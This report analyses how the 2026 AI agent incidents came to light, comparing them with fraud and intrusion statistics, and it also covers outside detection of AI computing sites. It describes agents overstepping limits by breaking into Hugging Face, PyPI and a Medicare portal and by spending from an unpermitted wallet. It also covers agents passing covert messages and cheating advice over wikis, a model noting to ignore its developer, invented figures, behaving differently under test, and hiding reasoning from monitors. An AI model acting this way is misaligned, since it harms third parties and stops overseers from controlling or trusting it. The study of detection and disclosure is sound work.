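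In 2024, victims were the first to notice only 43 per cent of intrusions, so they may have become better at finding them since. But Mandiant's clients and their attackers also change from year to year. The company's cases exclude small break-ins that firms handle without help and intrusions, such as spying, that nobody has discovered. The 14 days also don't cover the full discovery lag, because they end when the victim finds out, which may be long before the public does. Mandiant's casework is still a closer comparison for the AI agent intrusions of 2026 than either set of frauds.

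### The selection effect

All three counts leave out wrongdoing that nobody found. Dyck and colleagues point out that their sample also leaves out frauds that never became public because companies caught them early. Boards and internal auditors may stop many frauds this way, so the 30 per cent that companies revealed themselves probably understates how much wrongdoing companies find.

Selection can also distort the comparison between outsiders and insiders. Suppose that 100 frauds leave clues in published accounts and another 200 leave none. Outsiders expose 60 of the first group, and insiders expose 20 of the second. A researcher who counts the 80 exposed frauds will find that outsiders discovered 75 per cent of them. But 180 of the 220 frauds still secret left no clues for outsiders to find, so the count, though accurate, would be a poor guide to who could expose the rest.

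To correct for this, a researcher needs a group of companies in which almost every fraud comes to light. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in the Enron scandal came close to providing one. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but that affected some companies much more than others.

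Andersen had audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed US companies. From late 2001 its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts. Journalists, short sellers and the clients' directors also examined these companies more closely, because they feared or hoped that one of them was another Enron. The economists counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, because until then nobody could have foreseen this scrutiny and behaved better as a result.

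The calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, at some unknown rate f. The second is that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. If ordinary detection exposes a fraction d of frauds, then

- share of Andersen's former clients with an exposed fraud = f
- share of other companies with an exposed fraud = d × f
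- second share divided by the first = d

For example, if frauds were discovered at 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients and 1 per cent of other companies, ordinary detection would find one fraud in three.

The estimated detection rate, d, was 29 per cent for frauds that auditors exposed, 34 per cent for accounts that companies later had to correct, 47 per cent for securities fraud in general and 52 per cent for cases in which the SEC took action over accounting. The economists put most trust in the first two estimates, because the new auditors were looking for false accounts and were less likely to discover other misconduct, such as price-fixing. Their best overall estimate was 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45. They calculated that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. An earlier version of *How Pervasive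 Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) had put the detection rate at one quarter and the proportion of companies committing fraud at one in seven.

### How reliable is the one-third estimate?

To check whether Andersen was a worse auditor than its rivals, and so had clients with more fraud to find, the economists compared 483 of its clients with 1,792 other companies in 1998–2000. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. They had to correct their accounts slightly more often (16.4 per cent compared with 13.7), but this could be chance. If the difference was real, the estimate for corrected accounts would rise from 34 to about 41 per cent.

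The second assumption is harder to believe, since even determined auditors miss things. About a quarter of Andersen's former clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If the scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the frauds, then ordinary detection finds about 26 per cent instead of 33. The Enron scandal probably also made auditors and regulators more suspicious of companies that had never used Andersen, so those companies' frauds would have come out more often than usual. Both errors make ordinary detection look better than it is, so Dyck and colleagues treat one third as an upper limit.

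Their result also suggests that many hidden frauds were not especially well hidden, since about three times as many came out once people with access to the books had a strong reason to examine them. However, the experiment cannot show who would have exposed these frauds in normal times. It increased the pressure on insiders and outsiders at once, so both rates in the two-route model rose together.

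### How far the figures apply to disasters

Listed companies have to publish accounts, and many people earn a living by looking for mistakes in them. Short sellers and analysts alone exposed 43 of the 216 frauds. A military laboratory doesn't publish regular reports on its filters, and nobody makes money by betting against it. The corporate figures therefore probably exaggerate the role of outsiders in discovering disasters that leave only a weak trace. They may understate it for disasters that leave a strong trace, such as fallout, because managers can't hide that by leaving it out of a report.

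Outsiders also get more chances to notice wrongdoing that continues over time. A company that has invented profits must usually keep lying in each new report, and the pollution in the Volkswagen and CFC-11 cases went on for years. But the release at Sverdlovsk was over within a day, and nobody could sample the cloud later.

The one-third estimate should not be used as a detection rate for disasters, because it applies to large American companies under heavy financial scrutiny around the year 2000. An explosion that kills hundreds of people in an open city is much more likely to become public than a false balance sheet. A slow poisoning that resembles ordinary illness may be much less likely to become public, and no event comparable to Arthur Andersen's collapse has yet made it possible to estimate how many such poisonings remain hidden.

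The findings about insiders probably apply beyond fraud. Employees often knew about frauds but seldom exposed them, except where the law offered a large reward. Workers at a laboratory or power plant face similar risks if they speak and can rarely expect millions of dollars for it. Danger to human life might give them a stronger motive than falsified accounts would, though hundreds of people knew about the Tuskegee study and very few objected.

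The intrusion figures apply best to harms with an identifiable victim who keeps good records. A company can search its logs for an intruder, but a family near a leaking factory has no comparable record of the air it breathed. If half of Mandiant's clients had to learn of an intrusion from someone else, victims without such records will probably miss a larger share of the harm done to them.

None of the three counts measures who supplied proof of what the wrongdoers knew. Dyck and colleagues set out to identify who first brought each fraud to light and did not try to establish intent. An employee who handed over the decisive emails a month after a newspaper exposed the fraud would not appear in their table.

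## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected an intruder in its own network, as about half of Mandiant's clients had done the year before. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing. Over the next three months, AI companies, a British government institute and independent researchers found more agents that had entered or misused other people's systems. Most of these agents were being trained or tested, and in several cases their developers learned what the agents had done only weeks or months later.

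### Hugging Face: a victim without a suspect

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Agents broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. The company's security software, which uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones, soon flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents had carried out the entire attack, and the company had reported it to law enforcement.

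Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. Staff first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. They still could not tell who was responsible. The agents ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had never released, but staff thought the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a downloadable model that had none.

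OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to a system. Investigators found that OpenAI's agents had also collected Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were the attacker, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

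OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that this was five days after Hugging Face's announcement and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

Identifying the attacker required information from both companies. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but no suspect, while OpenAI had found misbehaving agents but did not yet know what they had attacked. After OpenAI asked about the stolen credentials, it would have had trouble hiding its involvement, which it announced within about a day.

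### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees had seen related behaviour before the attack. In late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert of 19 July, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Two more warnings came in between. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using an internal software store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The store crashed on 4 July, and an alert the next day led investigators to discover that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on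 7 July. The activity that led to the Hugging Face attack began on 8 July.

In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response. It said the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. If OpenAI's own account is accurate, the company had the information but had not passed it to the people who needed it, which is different from deciding to hide it.

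OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days in its offices. A review of that week could not establish what employees had understood in May and June.

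### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to look for similar incidents. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three intrusions into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

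All three happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude had gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it had published a malicious program on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The program stayed there for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans such programs for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

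PyPI's security software had already removed the program automatically, so an outsider had detected a trace of the incident, but probably only as ordinary malware. Nothing suggests that PyPI or the security company connected it to an AI test before Anthropic told them.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth intrusion, from January, because the AI agents searching the records overlooked a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious.

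Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. Researchers later reran parts of the PyPI incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept taking harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also concluded that its own claims about what Claude believed had been too strong.

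This correction required the full transcripts and the ability to rerun the model, and the victims had neither. But Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reviews the reasoning in a model's transcripts afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to classify the incident as one where nothing real was at stake.

### Incidents that outside testers found

Irregular had also been testing OpenAI's models. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified it of the three intrusions, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a similar exercise. The website's address happened to match the name of the fictional target.

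Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found an incident in one of its own tests. The test began on 25 July, and the institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). It had identified 19 unauthorised events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another company's models. The institute reported the incident publicly on 4 August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the test.

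The institute and Irregular are outside the AI companies, but they were running the tests that went wrong, so their reports count as self-disclosure by the testers rather than external detection. The institute knew which models it was running and did not have to work out which were responsible. It found the problem through monitoring within three days of the start of the test, whereas Anthropic's intrusions went unnoticed for months because nobody had reviewed the logs closely enough.

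### The German wiki: spam that turned out to be AI agents

DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone could edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Agents began posting links there on 24 May 2026. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting the posts as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. These dates come from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

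The agents were using the wiki to exchange answers to tasks that OpenAI had set them, along with advice on how to cheat. Anyone who opened the wiki could read the messages, but almost nobody visited it. The moderator had noticed evidence of the exchange without recognising what it was. Kuhn distinguished between noticing something and recognising what it is in his account of the discovery of oxygen.

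In late August four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, recognised the posts as the work of AI agents. They had started looking for rogue agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of software an AI agent might be able to write to, and its suggestions included old wikis. They then checked sites of each kind and rebuilt DseWiki's deleted pages from its edit history.

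*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September) describes several clues that the users were AI agents. They posted at superhuman speed, called one another agents and concentrated on technical questions like those in AI tests.

The researchers suspected OpenAI for three reasons. About half of the users had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the wiki.

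The names alone would have been weak evidence, because anyone can call themselves "OpenAIResearcher", and Microsoft's cloud service has many other customers. The visits were stronger evidence, since OpenAI's employees had little reason to look at an abandoned German wiki unless they were investigating their own agents. OpenAI removed most of the remaining doubt on 5 September, when it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it called the "wiki incident".

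### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. They said the company had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some investigators at OpenAI had wanted to look more widely at such activity, but others, including legal advisers, had resisted.

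OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. A spokesperson added that the wiki did not belong in the report on the Hugging Face incident because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. According to Nolan, OpenAI did not say in its 5 September statement when it had learned about the wiki. OpenAI argued that the AI industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and said it was "past time" to define one, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*.

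The timing of the employees' visits could show when OpenAI first knew, but the published accounts differ. Seetharaman and Satter report that the visits came after the episode, which would fit the sources' claim that officials had known for weeks. Nolan reports that the agents stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. If those visits happened in June, someone at the company probably knew more than two months before the public did. But a training run can also end on schedule, so the sudden stop does not prove that anyone intervened.

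The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. US Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face breach he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. The refusal would be evidence of concealment if OpenAI knew about the wiki by then, but nobody has established that it did.

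Willison doubts that OpenAI tried to cover the incident up, because the evidence was on public websites. This is a reasonable objection, but public evidence can go unnoticed. The general public overlooked the published Tuskegee papers for decades, and thousands of messages on the wiki had been public for about three months before anyone outside OpenAI is known to have recognised them.

Outsiders established what had happened and who was responsible, and insiders then provided evidence about what the company knew. Volkswagen's cheating came to light in the same order, but more than a year passed between the outsiders' measurements and the insider's disclosure. With the wiki, the outsiders' findings and the insiders' evidence appeared in the same news story. The insiders might have stayed silent if reporters had not already had the researchers' findings.

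### More sites, found by volunteers

Once people knew what the agents' messages looked like, they found more. Within hours of the Reuters story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. He belonged to the online group Swarmchasers, which soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

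One of the websites agents reached was a wiki that a high school teacher had built for a chemistry class. Agents edited it about 30 times between May and July, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found traces of agents in public statistics on visits to Vanderbilt University's website. They had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times, and the log showed their queries for FBI crime data.

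On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reported more than ten newly discovered sites. The counts of 10, 12 and 14 probably overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the total.

The volunteers' findings are also less certain than the discovery of the German wiki. Axios reports that most of the sites contained only a handful of posts, nobody had independently confirmed many of them, and most had no proven link to any company. By 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Text on a public page is easy to find once somebody knows what to search for, but it may not show which company was running the agent.

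### The Medicare portal: a breach the victim did not notice

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then obtained public and non-public data from the Medicare site. The report draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

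OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not noticed it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed the agency 29 days later, on 10 September. It sent the email to an address where the public can report security problems, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

The agency's security staff confirmed the weakness in their website on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) that agents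 might also have compromised three other government systems.

Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that emailing a public mailbox was unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI responded that it had notified the organisations concerned and was giving them technical information.

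The breach became public after 97 days. OpenAI apparently did not know about it for at least the first few weeks. It then knew for about a month before telling Services Australia, and the public found out two weeks after that. OpenAI may have taken a month because it was reluctant to disclose the breach, or because it had a backlog of incidents to investigate. The government was partly responsible for the final two-week delay, and the released messages show officials worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

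### The cases OpenAI published itself

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing incidents and published six more cases (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, OpenAI found 27 notes in which an unreleased model told itself to ignore its developer's instructions. In another, a model invented earnings figures after failing to find real ones. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

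By 16 October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest additions, all from June. OpenAI had not learned of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had tried to block it. In another, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

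The published accounts allow only a rough sorting by first discoverer:

- **Four cases added in October:** OpenAI appears to have found all of them in its own records.
- **Six cases published in September:** OpenAI probably found these too. They came largely from its training and testing, and neither Forlini nor Fried and Sabin mention an outside discoverer.
- **The other nine:** Forlini's total does not show who found them.

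Some of the 19 overlap with incidents already described, so adding them all to the other incidents would count some events twice. For example, one of the six September cases concerns agents that used OpenAI's internal software store as a message board, as they had before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who noticed, who attributed and who told the public

The table lists the main incidents in the order they began.

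| Incident | Began | First to notice | First to identify the developer | First to tell the public | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, 31 August or later | At least 7 months |
| Anthropic's first three reported intrusions | April or later | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
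| German wiki | 24 May | Moderator, 2 June, as spam | Outside researchers, late August | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 103 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australian prime minister, 24 September | 97 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days (10 until OpenAI was named) |
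| UK AI Security Institute's test | 25 July or later | The institute, 28 July | The institute, 28 July | The institute and OpenAI, 4 August | At most 10 days |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI's models | Not stated | Irregular, by 29 July | Irregular, by 29 July | OpenAI, 4 August | Unknown |

In five of the table's seven rows, the organisation running the agents noticed first. Outsiders noticed first in the other two, but neither the moderator nor Hugging Face could say whose agents they were. The developer or tester confirmed every incident, usually from its own logs.

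Most victims did not notice the intrusions, including Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic first reached. Hugging Face was unusual because it is an AI company with AI-assisted monitoring, and the attack on it involved thousands of actions over a weekend. An agent that copies a few files from a small company's website would be much harder to spot.

### How one discovery led to others

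Most of the discoveries were connected. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and it alerted Irregular two days before Irregular reported its own incident to OpenAI. The researchers who found the German wiki began their search after the Hugging Face attack, and their report led volunteers to more sites and prompted OpenAI's disclosure procedure. OpenAI's review of past runs, which uncovered the Medicare breach, probably also grew out of the Hugging Face investigation. Only the UK AI Security Institute's detection was clearly independent.

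Counting incidents by who discovered them first gives outsiders too little credit. Anthropic found all four of its intrusions itself, but it went looking because a victim had detected OpenAI's agents and OpenAI had then admitted responsibility.

OpenAI might have uncovered the Hugging Face attack without the victim's help. Its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, and the investigation led to Hugging Face's credentials within a day. It is less clear that OpenAI would have told the public. It has published cases that no outsider is known to have found, but only after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents had put it under heavy scrutiny.

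Anthropic's review resembles the extra scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients, which revealed frauds that ordinary checks had missed. Before 23 July, ordinary checks had found none of Anthropic's four known intrusions. That does not prove that the detection rate was close to zero, because checks with a 53 per cent chance of catching each intrusion would still miss all four about 5 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the four were independent, but all of them happened in environments built by the same partner, with the same kind of mistake.

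### What so few cases can show

The incidents show that both routes can work within days, but not how often each does. Which route made more of the discoveries depends on what counts as one incident. If every website the volunteers found is a separate incident, outsiders made most of the discoveries. If those sites are all part of one incident and each case on OpenAI's disclosure page counts separately, OpenAI made most of them.

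Developers also control much of the evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agents' misbehaviour, includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's safety reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that publishes detailed reports will appear in such a catalogue more often than one that publishes nothing, even if its agents behave better. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep the information investigators need and provide it on request, because records such as an agent's written reasoning can help identify the cause of an incident.

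The discovery lags are short partly because too little time has passed for long ones to appear. An agent incident from early 2026 that takes three years to come out cannot appear in any list until 2029. Insider disclosures are especially likely to be missing. If insiders reveal 10 per cent of secrets a year, as in the earlier example, they will have revealed only about 5 per cent after six months. The fact that no incident has yet been exposed by an insider alone is therefore weak evidence that insiders will not matter.

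Even in the cases that are now public, it is also hard to tell whether a company concealed an incident or didn't know about it. Anthropic disclosed its first three intrusions within a week of finding them, so it seems not to have known about them earlier. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for a month before it told Services Australia, and its staff reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks. Dated internal messages could show whether managers had decided to keep these incidents quiet or were still working out what had happened. So far, the public has only the companies' accounts, a few anonymous sources and the Australian government's side of the correspondence.

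## What outsiders can observe of AI developers and what only staff know

Outsiders can discover an AI incident only if it leaves a trace beyond the developer's computers. The OpenAI agents that exchanged answers on a German wiki left thousands of posts that anyone could read. Other OpenAI agents used the company's internal software store as a message board, where nobody outside the company could have found their messages.

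### Six kinds of incident and their traces

An AI incident might be an agent breaking into a stranger's website, a manager hiding a bad test result, or the theft of a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The table compares these three kinds of incident with three others.

| Incident | Trace outside | Who could notice | What they would need for proof |
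|---|---|---|---|
| Agents act on other people's systems | Log entries, changed files, strange posts | Victims, security companies, volunteers | The developer's logs, which link the agent to a model and a task |
| A released model behaves harmfully | Conversations, deleted files, lost money | Users | Training records and internal messages |
| Someone steals model weights | None, unless the thief publishes, sells or misuses the copy | Intelligence agencies watching the thief | The developer's access logs, or the stolen copy |
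| Agents misbehave only on the developer's own network | None | Nobody outside | Transcripts of what the agents did |
| A developer suppresses safety-test results | Perhaps a mismatch with other people's tests | Independent testers, after release | The original results and evidence of a decision to hide them |
| A state runs a secret AI programme | Buildings, power use, chip purchases | Intelligence agencies, satellite analysts | Documents or testimony about the work |

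Even a strong trace may not show that AI was involved. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service, which began when an AI coding tool decided to delete and rebuild part of the system. Customers could see that the service was down, but they could not have told from the outage that an AI agent had caused it.

Users can see how a released model behaves, but its developer has the best evidence of the cause. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then explained that somebody had changed the chatbot's standing instructions. A few weeks earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which looked beneficial separately, had combined badly. Both cases appear in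 *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which argues that investigators need activity logs, documents about the system and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases usually lack such material because companies contribute to them voluntarily.

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even the developer may not notice the theft. If the thief then runs the copy in private, the public has nothing to observe.

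### What users post about AI agents

Users of released models sometimes publish the evidence themselves. Shaffer Shane and his co-authors at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched the social network X for examples of scheming and related behaviour, such as ignoring instructions. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developer or user intended.

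The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained words suggesting either scheming or surprise, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420 that the researchers treated as transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that scheming or related misbehaviour was a more likely explanation than an ordinary mistake. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which reduced the 895 posts that scored at least 5 to 698 incidents.

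The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about misbehaving AI does not by itself explain the increase. But several products that let AI models act on their own came out during those months, so there were more agents that users could catch misbehaving. The researchers could not calculate how often agents misbehave, because nobody outside the developers knows how many tasks the agents carried out without trouble.

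Most of the incidents were minor. Of the 698, 516 scored 5 and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh wrote about the attack himself, and the agent's owner later shared its instructions, which had not called for such an attack.

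The scoring is a weak point. The researchers tested it on 52 posts, where Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. A test this small cannot measure a low rate of false alarms. Yet if Claude had wrongly given high scores to just 0.2 per cent of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 high-scoring posts would be mistakes.

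Shaffer Shane and colleagues list other limits. X attracts technology professionals, so the sample probably contains too many coding agents and too few chatbots in schools or clinics. Confidentiality rules prevent many professionals from posting transcripts, and other users may not recognise what they have seen. Some screenshots may be fake. It is also hard to tell an agent that pursues its own goal from one that has misunderstood its instructions.

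The method is more likely to miss concealed harms, because it depends on a user who sees the conversation and is free to share it. Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents were in training or tests, where only people working for the developer or its partners could have taken a screenshot.

### Models that recognise a test

Anyone can test a released model, but the results may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use. Some models detect signs of a test and behave differently, much as Volkswagen's cars did, though a model may do so without any engineer having intended it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite an experiment in which models did worse on a test when a high score would have made their developers less likely to deploy them.

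An AI model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes it harder for outsiders to expose a developer that has hidden a bad result. Carder's team avoided a similar problem by testing Volkswagen's cars on the road. A tester can likewise disguise a test as real work, but a capable model may still recognize it. If it does, a clean result from an independent laboratory proves little. The developer can also blame an alarming result on the laboratory's test setup, as Volkswagen did.

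Evidence from real use is more reliable than evidence from tests, but models can mistake real use for a test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found conversations in which Google's Gemini assumed an ordinary user was testing it and shaped its answers to make a good impression.

Developers can study a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. Outsiders often see less, because users read another model's summary of Claude's reasoning. Even the full reasoning may mislead. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites an experiment in which models learned to hide their intentions after researchers penalised them for writing about cheating.

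### Finding computing sites from outside

A state or company that trains a large model in secret still needs thousands of chips, along with power and cooling. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images, building permits and company statements to find large data centres. Its analysts look for rows of fans, backup generators and an electrical substation. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they then estimate a site's computing power from its cooling equipment:

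IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips in a data center from its cooling capacity. After allowing for heat from lighting and power supplies, they estimate the power used by the IT equipment, then divide it by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment use. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Figures in a permit document imply about 212 megawatts.

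On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The catalogue includes sites in countries where companies disclose little. *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing data centres.

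Small computing sites are much harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculated that satellites can detect most undisguised sites equivalent to at least 10,000 H100s. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment stands out because the building is fairly small. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

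The 10-megawatt detection threshold rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four below it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious, and describes satellite images as better for tracking construction at known sites than for finding new ones.

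Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites equivalent to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed site is possible but would be extremely difficult to maintain. An ordinary industrial building would be the easiest disguise, because lorries and staff could come and go without attracting attention.

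Electricity records could reveal some hidden data centers, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. A state could also avoid the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

Chip sales may give outsiders better evidence, although knowing who bought a chip does not show where it is now. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even classified programmes have probably bought chips through traceable channels, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial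 Superintelligence* (2025).

These methods work well for harms that are visible from above. In 2024 xAI received permission to run 15 temporary gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. By April 2025, photographs taken from a chartered plane showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

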